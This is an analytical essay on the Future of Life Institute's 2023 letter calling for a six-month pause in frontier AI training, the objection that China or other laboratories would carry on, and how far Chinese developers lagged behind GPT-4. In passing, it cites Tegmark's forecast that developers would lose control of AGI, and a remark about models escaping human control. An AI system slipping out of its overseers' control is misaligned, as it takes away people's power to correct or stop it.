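# The 2023 letter asking for a six-month AI training pause, and the objection that others would carry on

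## The letter and the objection to it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developer, OpenAI, had released it earlier the same month. The laboratories did not pause. A year later, FLI's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre, 2024).

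Many critics replied in 2023 that a pause would only change who built the next models. They argued that whoever stopped would lose their place at the frontier (the most capable AI models at a given time, and their developers) to China or to laboratories that had carried on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a continuing fear among American laboratories and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would lose the frontier to China.

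### What FLI asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). FLI's letter is dated 22 March, but it seems to have reached the wider public almost a week later. *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (Daily Nous, 2023) reported over 1,100 signatures by the night of 28 March, and Fortune (2023) covered the letter the next day.

FLI wanted the pause to begin immediately, last at least six months, be "public and verifiable", and "include all key actors". If laboratories could not arrange this quickly, FLI said governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

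FLI justified the pause by arguing that laboratories had entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. The dangers it listed ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation. It also argued that the time had come for two measures that OpenAI had written might be important "at some point": independent review before training future systems, and an agreement among the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of the computation they used.

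During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Systems that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would meanwhile set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and settle who is liable for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), first published on 31 March, says this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments published on 12 April, describes a pause that would last until the laboratories had the protocols in place. Six months was therefore a minimum, which matters for the objection because each further month gives more time to a developer that has not stopped.

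The pause would not have affected most of the industry's work. FLI wrote that it was not asking for "a pause on AI development in general", and its FAQ exempted systems already on the market and most research. The pause would have applied to "a very small pool of actors" able to train systems beyond GPT-4. FLI wanted laboratories to make their existing models more accurate and safer.

Developers that observed the pause could also have continued small experiments, which are more useful to a frontier developer than their size suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. The company also forecast its score on part of a programming test from models trained with at most one thousandth. A developer could therefore have kept learning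 how to build its next model during the pause, and postponed only the large training run.

### How to measure "more powerful than GPT-4"

The letter does not define "more powerful". In the FAQ, FLI proposed measuring power by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run that produces a model. During a training run, the developer's chips process a large body of text, usually for weeks or months, and adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the text well. FLI wrote that most researchers considered training compute a good proxy for how powerful a system is, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold.

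The institute added practical reasons in its brief. Governments can measure compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and a few suppliers dominate the market for the specialised chips that provide it. A model such as GPT-4 needed thousands of these chips running for months.

This yardstick was hard to apply because only OpenAI knew how much compute it had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had withheld that figure, along with the model's size and hardware, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. FLI relied instead on an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, which put GPT-4's training compute at roughly eight times that of the next closest model and about seventy times that of OpenAI's earlier GPT-3. Neither the letter nor the FAQ contains a numerical threshold. FLI also acknowledged that better algorithms would reduce the resources that training requires,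 so over a long moratorium a fixed threshold would allow models more capable than GPT-4.

The condition that the pause be verifiable raised a similar problem, because the letter included no method of checking. In the brief, FLI recommended that governments monitor compute use in data centres, that cloud providers check who their large customers are, and that chips carry firmware able to alert regulators to unauthorised large runs. All of these measures needed new rules, and some needed new hardware. A voluntary pause that began in March 2023 would have relied largely on what the laboratories disclosed about themselves.

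### Who wrote it and who signed

FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook. They also consulted the heads of several NGOs that work on AI. According to the FAQ, the other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign.

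The copy of the letter that FLI produced on 5 May 2023 shows 27,565 signatures, and by August 2026 FLI's page showed 31,810. The earliest counts may be somewhat unreliable because someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had not signed. FLI then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

The signatories include Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed, as did Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. FLI's list of prominent signatories does not include the chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the laboratories whose leaders FLI credited with acknowledging the risks. Musk and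 Mostaque ran companies with a stake in AI, though, and both went on building models.

*Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) quotes Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president, as saying that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main aim was to make people feel safe discussing one. By September 2023 he was lobbying for the government to force companies to pause, according to MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023). The letter had proposed a government moratorium only as a fallback, so his lobbying gave the idea more weight than the letter did.

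### The replaceability objection

The critics' reply is the replaceability objection: a developer's pause changes little, or makes things worse, because others would do the same work in its place. Critics seldom set out the steps. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The pause would bind only some developers.
2. The others would continue.
3. They would reach or pass the frontier as a result.
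4. The world would be worse off with them in front.

Each case below, whether a critic's argument or a company's conduct, is assessed for which of these four premises it supports and which it weakens.

If the first three premises are true, a pause would achieve almost nothing, because someone else would build equally capable models at about the same time. The fourth premise is needed to show that a pause would be harmful. Someone who accepts the first three but thinks the rival developers are no worse than the ones that stopped can still see little harm in trying. How much a pause could achieve depends on the third premise. If the developers that carry on remain behind the point where the leader stopped, the most advanced models get no more capable during that period, and the world gains that much time.

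The words "as a result" in the third premise also restrict what can count as evidence. The leading laboratories did not pause, so nobody has observed how followers respond to a pause. If a follower matched GPT-4 in 2024, for example, that would show it had the ability to do so, but not that a pause in 2023 would have put it ahead.

The objection has two versions, which depend on different premises. In the version about China, the developers who continue are under another government, so an American moratorium would not bind them. This version depends mainly on the third premise, that Chinese developers had the chips and skill to catch up, and on the fourth, which here is a judgment about rival states. FLI replied briefly that six months is too little time for others to catch up.

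In the version about non-participating laboratories, the developers that continue may be a few miles away and subject to the same laws. A national moratorium would bind them, so the first premise holds only while the pause is voluntary. The fourth premise here depends on whether the laboratory that stops is more careful than the one that overtakes it. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument that if Anthropic is the laboratory most concerned about safety, the future looks worse once a less cautious one has overtaken it. The post rejects this argument because it ignores many other effects that a pause by one laboratory could have. That is a fair criticism of the fourth premise, which considers only which laboratory is ahead. FLI had a different answer, that a public commitment by all laboratories would relieve the pressure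 of competition.

### Unilateral and coordinated pauses

In a unilateral pause, one developer or country pauses while others continue. A coordinated pause includes all the developers able to train frontier models, with a way to check that they comply. FLI asked for a coordinated pause, which it said should be "verifiable" and include "all key actors".

The objection applies directly to a unilateral pause, because its first premise, that others would carry on, is true by definition. That premise is false by definition if the pause is coordinated, so the critic has to argue instead that the laboratories and governments would never agree, or that some of them would cheat. These are serious doubts about whether a coordinated pause could come about, but they do not show that it would fail if it did.

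A coordinated pause would also have affected leaders and followers differently. FLI set the ceiling at the level of GPT-4, and a laboratory below it could have kept training until it reached that level. Cottier estimated that even the developer of the next closest model had room for a run eight times as large. Followers could therefore have caught up with OpenAI while fully complying with the pause, so the "reach" part of the third premise would still hold, but the "pass" part would require someone to defect.

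Many arrangements fall between a coordinated pause and a unilateral one. A moratorium imposed by the United States alone would have bound every American laboratory and no Chinese one, so it would have been coordinated for a company in California but unilateral for the US government. *We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers such partial pauses and the worry that developers less concerned about risk would race ahead, further worsening the ratio of progress in capabilities to progress in protective measures. The essay leaves open whether the various forms of partial pause would be good.

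*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes how developers could coordinate a pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it, and other developers are told of the result and pause related work too. The developers then investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet set safety thresholds. A test result starts this pause, whereas FLI's would have started for everyone at once. A 2026 Lawfare article explains that an agreement is the key element of a case under Section 1, the part of American antitrust law that covers collusion. Laboratories that promise each other to stop may therefore have a legal problem that a laboratory avoids by stopping on its own.

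The distinction limits what a company's conduct in 2023 can prove. A laboratory that kept training while its rivals did the same confirmed the second premise only for a world without an agreement. Its conduct does not show whether it would have stopped if the others had. People can accept the objection in full and still conclude that coordination is necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies who reason this way. They argue that no single company or country can slow down alone, so the American government should back an international effort to control the pace.

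### Training and release

FLI asked laboratories to stop training, but the public mostly sees releases, which can come months later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. In *Our approach to AI safety*, OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months of that time making the model safer. In its launch post, *GPT-4*, the company reported that its staff had already been using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming.

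If all laboratories had begun a six-month pause on 22 March 2023, it would have ended on 22 September. A laboratory that finished a training run in February and released the model in June would have complied, although it would have looked like a violation to outsiders. A laboratory that trained a larger model all summer and released it the following spring would have broken the pause, but outsiders would have seen no sign of this until months after the pause ended. The useful evidence on the second premise is therefore when a developer's large training runs began and ended, which companies seldom publish. A rule that restricted releases would likewise miss the training itself, and *We're not ready* gives restrictions on deploying language models but not on training them as its example of "totally mis-aimed regulation".

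Judging the third premise by release dates can also mislead. OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before releasing it. A follower that released an equal model in March 2024 would be one year behind by release date, but more than a year behind in fact unless it had held its own model back for as long.

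## Schmidt, the Senate and the Pentagon: the argument that a pause would help China

Almost as soon as FLI's letter became public, American critics argued that a pause would help China. Over the next five weeks, a former chief executive of Google, a senator, a general, two Pentagon officials, three witnesses at a Senate hearing and the country's largest business lobby spoke against a pause. They all worried about losing to foreign rivals, usually China, but they meant different things by losing.

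### Who made the argument

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, was one of the first to make this argument. In Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense* (29 March 2023), he said that unless China showed evidence of stopping too, the United States would be restricting itself for six months "while China does not". He thought this could leave the country at a "six months to a year disadvantage". But JD Vance, then a Republican senator and now the vice president, told Fox News that he was inclined to agree with Musk and Wozniak about being cautious.

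General Paul Nakasone, who headed both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, testified to a House subcommittee the next day. According to MeriTalk's *Cyber Command Chief*, he described the American military's advantage over China in AI as "tenuous" and warned that it would weaken if private companies stopped developing their systems. He also said that partnership with the private sector gave the United States an advantage that no other country had, according to the hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Cyberspace Operations* (2024).

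Richards (2023) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce on 6 April that it was "safe to assume" that undemocratic countries would not pause and would use the time to gain a strategic advantage. He pointed to China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and to Ernie Bot, a chatbot that the Chinese search company Baidu had released a few weeks earlier.

Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, told the Australian Financial Review in early April that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). He now chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that studies how the United States can compete with China in AI and other technologies. He also thought people might be understating the dangers of AI, and he warned of a "race to the bottom" in which companies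 release systems without knowing what they are doing. He wanted the industry to agree on safeguards itself because he expected the government's response to be clumsy.

The longest discussion took place on 19 April, when Rounds raised the letter at a Senate cybersecurity subcommittee hearing. The official transcript is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Rounds asked whether anyone could expect other countries to take a break, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while they continued. He thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us".

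Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, replied that a verifiable international agreement would be "close to impossible". He said it was unclear how the United States would use a pause, or whether it could use one to let democracies lead on norms and standards. Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military. He asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", apart from the United States having given the adversary the advantage. Josh Lospinoso, the head of the military cybersecurity company Shift5, called a pause unworkable. He expected adversaries to carry on, and the United States to fall behind and give up its leadership on ethics.

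Two Pentagon officials made the same case at a conference in Baltimore on 3 May. John Sherman, the chief information officer, said, "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO*. Craig Martell, the department's first chief digital and AI officer, said the country would lose its leadership in AI if it stopped for six months.

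### Three claims in one

These speakers mixed three claims: that China would catch up technically, that the United States would lose its say over the norms that govern AI, and that nobody knew how to use the six months. The first two are replaceability claims, because they depend on what others would do while American laboratories paused. The third is not, because it would apply even if no other country had an AI industry.

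The table shows who made which claim. A dash means that the point does not appear in the speaker's reported remarks.

| Speaker | China would gain technically | The US would lose its say over norms | Unclear use of the six months | On a pause that included China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Yes | — | Yes | Wanted evidence that China would stop; doubted enforcement |
| Nakasone | Yes | — | — | — |
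| Richards | Yes | Yes | — | Assumed that China would refuse |
| Schmidt | Yes | In separate testimony to Congress | — | — |
| Matheny | Implied | Yes | Yes | Thought verification close to impossible |
| Sankar | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |
| Lospinoso | Yes | Yes | — | Assumed that adversaries would carry on |
| Sherman | Yes | — | — | Thought a global halt virtually impossible |
| Martell | Yes | — | — | — |

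### Catching up

The technical claim assumes that the others would continue and that they would reach or pass the frontier as a result. The critics could reasonably expect China to continue, given its stated ambition to lead, but they offered much less evidence that it could catch up in six months.

Rounds and Martell came closest to quantifying how much a pause would help China. A country that stops for six months loses about six months of its lead, provided that its rival advances no faster than the country itself would have. It falls behind only if its lead was shorter than that. Neither man said how long the American lead was. Nakasone's word "tenuous" suggests a short one, but he was talking about the military's advantage rather than the gap between OpenAI and its nearest Chinese competitor.

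The Senate witnesses mentioned timescales much longer than six months. Lospinoso cited a national commission's 2021 warning that China would surpass the United States within a decade if trends continued. Matheny described the United States as the current leader and gave 2030 as China's target. Such trends may be a good reason to worry about a long or repeated pause, but they are little help in judging what China could have done between March and September 2023.

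Matheny also gave a reason to doubt that China would catch up quickly. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it later restricted exports of the equipment for making them. He expected these controls to delay China's access to high-performance computing. They would have stayed in force during a pause, so Chinese developers could have used the time to try to overtake GPT-4, but with fewer chips than they wanted.

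The military part of the argument has a different weakness. The officials and witnesses wanted to protect a battlefield advantage, but by their own account the military was barely using frontier models. Sankar told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Defense Department could not run any of the leading language models on its secret networks. Lospinoso said most major weapons systems were not ready for AI because the department struggled to get even simple data out of them. Martell told the Baltimore conference that clean data and a good dashboard would satisfy the vast majority of the AI requests he heard.

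A pause in training models beyond GPT-4 would not have affected any of this work, or the kind of weapon that Rounds described at the hearing, a munition that chose its own targets in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The critics could still reply that models trained in 2023 would matter to armies several years later. That is plausible, but the harm would then depend on whether China could keep any advantage it gained, which none of the critics discussed.

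When Senator Eric Schmitt asked the witnesses what kept them up at night, Matheny said he feared new cyber and biological weapons. He thought the most likely source was a model that an adversary had stolen from the United States or built with American technology. In his view, "the strongest argument for a pause" was that American laboratories needed to improve their security so that adversaries could not steal their models.

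This argument is about diffusion, the progress a follower makes by using the leader's published, copied or leaked work. If much of China's progress came this way, a pause by the leader would slow China too, because there would be fewer new ideas to copy and no stronger model to steal. Lospinoso made a related point when he said that guarding a model only gains time, because the knowledge behind it eventually gets out. Both men opposed the pause, but these remarks weaken the premise that a pause would let others reach the frontier. How much they weaken it depends on how much of their progress Chinese developers were making on their own.

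### Norms and values

The claim about norms concerns the fourth premise, that the world would be worse off if the other developers were ahead. Sankar explained it most clearly. China had said that its generative models must display socialist characteristics and must not enable the overthrow of the state, and he argued that these constraints would spread if such models became the standard AI for the rest of the world. Richards quoted Schmidt making a similar point to Congress about technology "imbued with Chinese values, not American values".

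The two countries' products do differ in this way, and people who care about free speech have good reason to want the American ones to spread. It is less clear how a pause would have led Chinese products to spread instead. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 during the pause, and Google could have sold an equally powerful model. To replace them within six months, a Chinese model would probably have had to be better than GPT-4 or much cheaper. The claim about norms therefore depends heavily on the claim about catching up, and adds little if Chinese developers were still well behind in September 2023.

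Countries can also influence norms by writing rules that others copy, and a pause might have helped with that. Matheny told the committee that safeguards would make the United States a "beacon for safety" and help it win allies, who were looking to it for guidance. FLI wanted laboratories and governments to spend the pause developing such rules and safeguards.

In TechTarget's report on the hearing, *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S*, Matheny seems to argue that a pause in development would also pause work on standards and policy. In the transcript, he says only that he does not know whether democracies could use the time well. Lospinoso did link development to standards, saying that the United States would abdicate its leadership on ethics if it was "not continuing to develop". He presumably reasoned that countries listen to whoever builds the best systems. That may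 be true over years, but a leading country that pauses for six months still has the best systems unless another country passes it in that time.

### What the six months were for

Sankar's question about the end of the pause was fair. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered in its FAQ that companies racing each other would "instead coordinate on how they can proceed more safely", while governments worked on the measures listed in the letter. FLI did not expect governments to finish those measures during the pause, but it hoped the pause would build political will. It said this was already happening, because UNESCO had used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics.

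The FAQ also cites research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, as a precedent. Scientists had halted experiments because of safety hazards. At the Asilomar conference in 1975 they agreed to prohibit certain experiments and designed rules for the rest, which FLI credits with leading to huge progress in biotechnology. Asilomar shows how researchers can use a halt to write rules, but it is a weaker answer to Rounds, who wanted to know what would happen if a rival power did not take part.

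Matheny's remark about theft suggests a more concrete use for the six months, improving security at a handful of laboratories. That is a smaller job than setting up new regulators and international standards, and its results are easier to check. It would also have protected the American lead, which was the other critics' stated concern.

### A pause that included China

FLI had asked for a coordinated pause, so the most relevant objections are those that consider a pause including China. Only Rounds, Matheny and Sherman addressed such a pause directly. Rounds's objection was conditional, since he asked for evidence that China would stop and doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on other countries. Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* paraphrases Sherman as suggesting that a global halt would be virtually impossible. Richards and Lospinoso assumed that rivals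 would refuse or carry on, while the others' reported remarks concern only a pause by the United States.

This was partly FLI's fault. The letter included no proposal for getting China to join the pause, so readers could reasonably conclude that only Americans would stop.

Matheny also told the senators how to make large training runs more visible. He wanted companies to report large computing clusters and training runs to the government, and cloud providers to check who their customers were. He wanted the intelligence agencies to collect far more information on AI developers in adversary states and their computing infrastructure. He also proposed long-term research into controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without security safeguards. FLI's brief had recommended several of the same measures.

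An agreement with China would need exactly these tools. Matheny may well have been right that nobody could verify a pause in April 2023, when most of them did not exist. But he called verification close to impossible for largely technical and political reasons, and those can change. He had no objection in principle to holding back a rival's progress. Later in the hearing, he proposed that the United States look for ways to slow other countries' AI by attacking their models and poisoning their training data.

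### FLI's reply: six months is too short

FLI answered the China argument in its FAQ on 31 March, before most of these critics had spoken. On whether a pause would let other countries catch up, it said that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", and that nobody "wins" by launching, or even developing, systems that are powerful, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable.

FLI's answer about time directly denies the third premise. If it is correct, the claim about catching up fails, and so does most of the claim about norms. But FLI gave no evidence for it. Both sides were making factual claims about Chinese developers, yet neither the FAQ nor the critics estimated how far behind any Chinese laboratory was.

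FLI's answer is also hard to reconcile with its admission that the safety work would take longer than six months. A pause has to be long enough to be useful but short enough that followers do not overtake the leader. A critic could accept FLI's answer and still oppose the extension that FLI would probably have needed.

### Tegmark's reply: a suicide race

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, argued that nobody would win a race to build advanced AI. In an episode of Lex Fridman's podcast recorded just before FLI published the letter, he said it "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". He was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can compete with the best humans at almost any task. GPT-4 itself did not frighten him, but he called it a baby technology and worried about what it would grow into.

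The argument rests on a prediction that developers would lose control of AGI. In Tegmark and Fridman's *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake* (2023), a clip from the podcast, Tegmark says he is "very confident" that this would happen to any company or group that built AGI very soon, as a black box that it did not understand. Losing control would be as bad for the country that built the system as for its rivals, so being first would bring no advantage. Euronews (2024) quotes a blunter version: "If you manage to go extinct who cares if you're Chinese, French, or American."

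Let *p* be the probability that whoever builds AGI first keeps control of it, and let *V* be the value to a country of being first rather than second if control holds. If control fails, both countries suffer the same loss whoever was first, so the expected advantage of winning is *p* × *V*. Tegmark puts *p* close to zero for systems built soon, which makes the expected advantage a tiny fraction of *V*, while someone who puts *p* at 0.9 would expect nine-tenths of it. Tegmark also thought that *p* would rise if researchers had more time, and was optimistic that they could eventually build AGI safely, so he wanted a delay rather than a permanent ban.

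Tegmark rejects the fourth premise because, if control fails, the world is no worse off with China ahead than with the United States ahead. By itself, though, this does not show that the United States should pause alone. If China carried on and lost control of its AGI, Americans would suffer the same disaster, only later or from a different company's system. His case for a pause therefore depends on China stopping as well.

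He thought China had its own reason to do so. "The U.S. doesn't need to convince China to not build AGI," he said in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). He argued that the Chinese government would want to avoid building AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants above all to stay in control. He made the same case in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, saying that China would not adopt AGI on a large scale without safety standards. On the podcast, he had put more weight on public pressure, which he hoped would make every country see that an out-of-control model is bad for all of them.

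The rules Sankar complained about, which require chatbots to uphold socialism, show that Beijing is willing to restrict its AI companies for the sake of control. But a government can restrict what models say while funding more powerful ones. CNBC noted that AI was a strategic priority for Beijing and that China's largest technology companies were building increasingly capable models. Beijing's wish for control would lead it to restrain those companies' progress only if officials shared Tegmark's prediction that they would lose control.

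Even then, the restraint would apply only to AGI, not to less capable systems. Rounds worried about a disadvantage of six months to a year in ordinary military and economic competition. China could have trained a model somewhat better than GPT-4, gained that advantage, and stopped long before the point Tegmark feared.

How well the "suicide race" reply works also depends on which danger a critic believes in, and it does not work against Martell. According to DefenseScoop, he said he was "scared to death" of generative AI, but he explicitly did not share Musk's fear of something like Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He thought that language models do not reason, and he worried that people would trust them too much. Someone who thinks this has no reason to believe that the leading country will lose control of its AI, so he would value the lead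 just as much.

Matheny feared deliberate misuse, such as an adversary using a model to develop a biological weapon. That risk makes it more important who has the most capable models. Among the critics, Schmidt is the most vulnerable to Tegmark's argument. He told the Australian Financial Review that as models get larger they show "emergent behavior we don't understand". If that behaviour might include escaping human control, he needed to explain why China would benefit from building such models first. He proposed continuing development while the industry agreed on safeguards, which would be enough only if the safeguards kept up with the models.

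### The argument in 2026

People in Washington still make the argument. In January 2026 a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that myths about the competition were leading policymakers towards "a losing path". The title of the testimony, FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), assumes the framing that Tegmark rejects. A witness does not speak for the government, but President Trump has taken a similar position. In late September 2026 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and then vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

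Opponents of the argument are more divided than they were in 2023. Some still dispute its facts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it "complete BS" to believe that China would carry on and win if the United States slowed down. Others, like the employees of frontier AI companies who called for an international effort, treat the argument as a reason to negotiate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included global cooperation among the steps in his September 2026 essay on slowing the frontier. They see the evidence Rounds demanded, that China is stopping too, as something for diplomats to pursue.

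Talks with China have also become more respectable in Washington. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought together Tegmark and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, on Capitol Hill. Zeng had signed FLI's letter. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, described the discussion as part of a debate over whether the two countries can discuss AI safety separately from their competition for technological leadership. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that both governments were considering putting AI on the agenda of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

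By September the governments had agreed to more. After a meeting between the two presidents, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. A channel for incidents does not limit what anyone trains, and Trump's refusal to slow down suggests his government does not intend it to. It does give the two countries somewhere to discuss verification, which Matheny thought close to impossible. Their next exchange is due by November 2026.

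## China's developers: whether they could have caught up in six months

FLI argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, while its critics assumed it was long enough. Later test results settle much of that disagreement in FLI's favor. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, no Chinese model reached GPT-4's level until May 2024, more than seven months after a pause would have ended. Chinese developers are closer to the frontier now, so FLI's argument is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023.

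### What Chinese developers released in 2023

Baidu went first, presenting Ernie Bot on 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and admitting users by invitation. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, followed on 11 April with Tongyi Qianwen, and later published smaller models from the same family under the name Qwen. From June, start-ups and research institutes released models with open weights, which anyone could download and run.

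Epoch's Capabilities Index combines models' results on different benchmarks into a single scale. The original GPT-4 scores 125.8, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family behind the first version of ChatGPT, scores 116.6. The table lists the main Chinese releases of 2023, with a dash where Epoch's data has no score.

| Release in 2023 | Developer | Model | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Baidu | Ernie Bot | — |
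| 11 April | Alibaba | Tongyi Qianwen | — |
| June | Baichuan | Baichuan-7B | 85.6 |
| June | Zhipu | ChatGLM2-6B | — |
| Early September | Baichuan | Baichuan2-13B | 100.2 |
| Late September | Alibaba | Qwen-14B | 111.8 |
| 17 October | Baidu | Ernie 4.0 | — |
| 2 November | 01.AI | Yi-34B | 117.3 |
| 29 November | DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM 67B | — |
| 30 November | Alibaba | Qwen-72B | — |

On 22 September, when a six-month pause would have ended, the best Chinese model that had been scored was Baichuan2-13B, about 26 points below GPT-4. Qwen-14B narrowed the gap to 14 points within days, and Yi-34B was level with GPT-3.5 in November. These scores are uncertain by several points in either direction. Yi-34B's range overlaps with GPT-4's, and Qwen-14B's range lies just below GPT-4's.

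The evidence is incomplete because all of the scored models have open weights. Baidu and Alibaba probably kept their best models private, and Epoch's data includes no Baidu model. But outside reports on Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, were unflattering. In the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) noted that Baidu's launch event had shown only prerecorded examples. They described users' reviews as mediocre at best and said the chatbot struggled with basic mathematics and translation.

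Baidu claimed in October that Ernie 4.0 was as good as GPT-4. Even if that was true, the model appeared more than three weeks after the pause would have ended.

### When a Chinese model matched GPT-4

According to Epoch, a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch's scores suggest that the model was DeepSeek-V2, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released on 7 May. V2 scores 125.5, slightly below GPT-4, but Epoch treats models within one point of each other as equal. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B reached almost the same score a month later, so the date does not depend on a single model.

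The calendar lag, meaning the time since the leader was at the level the follower has now reached, was therefore about 14 months for GPT-4. By a similar calculation, it was 11 months for the previous generation, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 at the end of November 2022 and Yi-34B appeared in November 2023. Chinese developers in 2023 were thus roughly a year behind, based on release dates.

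The lag was longer if counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. DeepSeek released its V2 model 21 months later. If it finished training V2 a month or two before release, it was 19 or 20 months behind OpenAI in reaching GPT-4's level.

Epoch's average of seven months since 2023 is lower partly because of how Epoch measures the gap. For each day, it finds the best Chinese model and counts back to the last day on which the leading American model was no better. GPT-4 stayed near the top for about a year, so the gap grew to 14 months and then fell sharply once a Chinese model matched it. The full 14 months is more useful for judging a pause, because it is how long a follower took to reach the level at which the leader would have stopped.

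### Chips

China's developers were working under American export controls. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two limits at once, on computing speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second limit matters because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips, which have to share results constantly. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard chips for training large models, exceeded both limits.

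Nvidia responded by making versions for China, the A800 and the H800, which exchanged data more slowly but computed about as fast for AI work. Chinese companies could legally buy these throughout the proposed pause. They could also use A100s they had bought earlier, and Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed out that the companies could legally rent advanced American chips from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

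The Commerce Department closed the first of these routes on 17 October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange and instead judged chips by their total computing performance and their performance per unit of area, which blocked the A800 and the H800. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American officials wanted to use chips as a chokepoint to slow China down. In 2023, however, China still had fairly wide access to chips.

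DeepSeek reported that it trained V2, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4, on H800s, which the original controls had allowed. The controls still made training more expensive and awkward, and Chinese chips were a poor substitute. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia chips and only three built with Chinese-made ones. One of the three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have been trained with much less computation than good practice recommends.

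A pause by American laboratories would not have given Chinese developers more chips, and China's chip industry, which was several generations behind, could not have supplied them in six months.

### China's rules on chatbots

Chinese companies also had to satisfy their own government. Rules in force from January 2023 required providers of generative AI to "dispel rumors" spread with their products. On 11 April, the day Alibaba presented Tongyi Qianwen, China's internet regulator published stricter draft rules, which would have required developers to ensure that their models' output and training data were true and accurate. That is nearly impossible for a model trained on billions of web pages. The draft would have applied to research and development as well as to products.

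The government relented that summer. Its final measures, published on 13 July and in force from 15 August, exempted research and development that did not offer a service to the public in China. They required developers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their data and output, which is much easier than guaranteeing it. Services able to influence public opinion still needed a security assessment. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months after presenting it.

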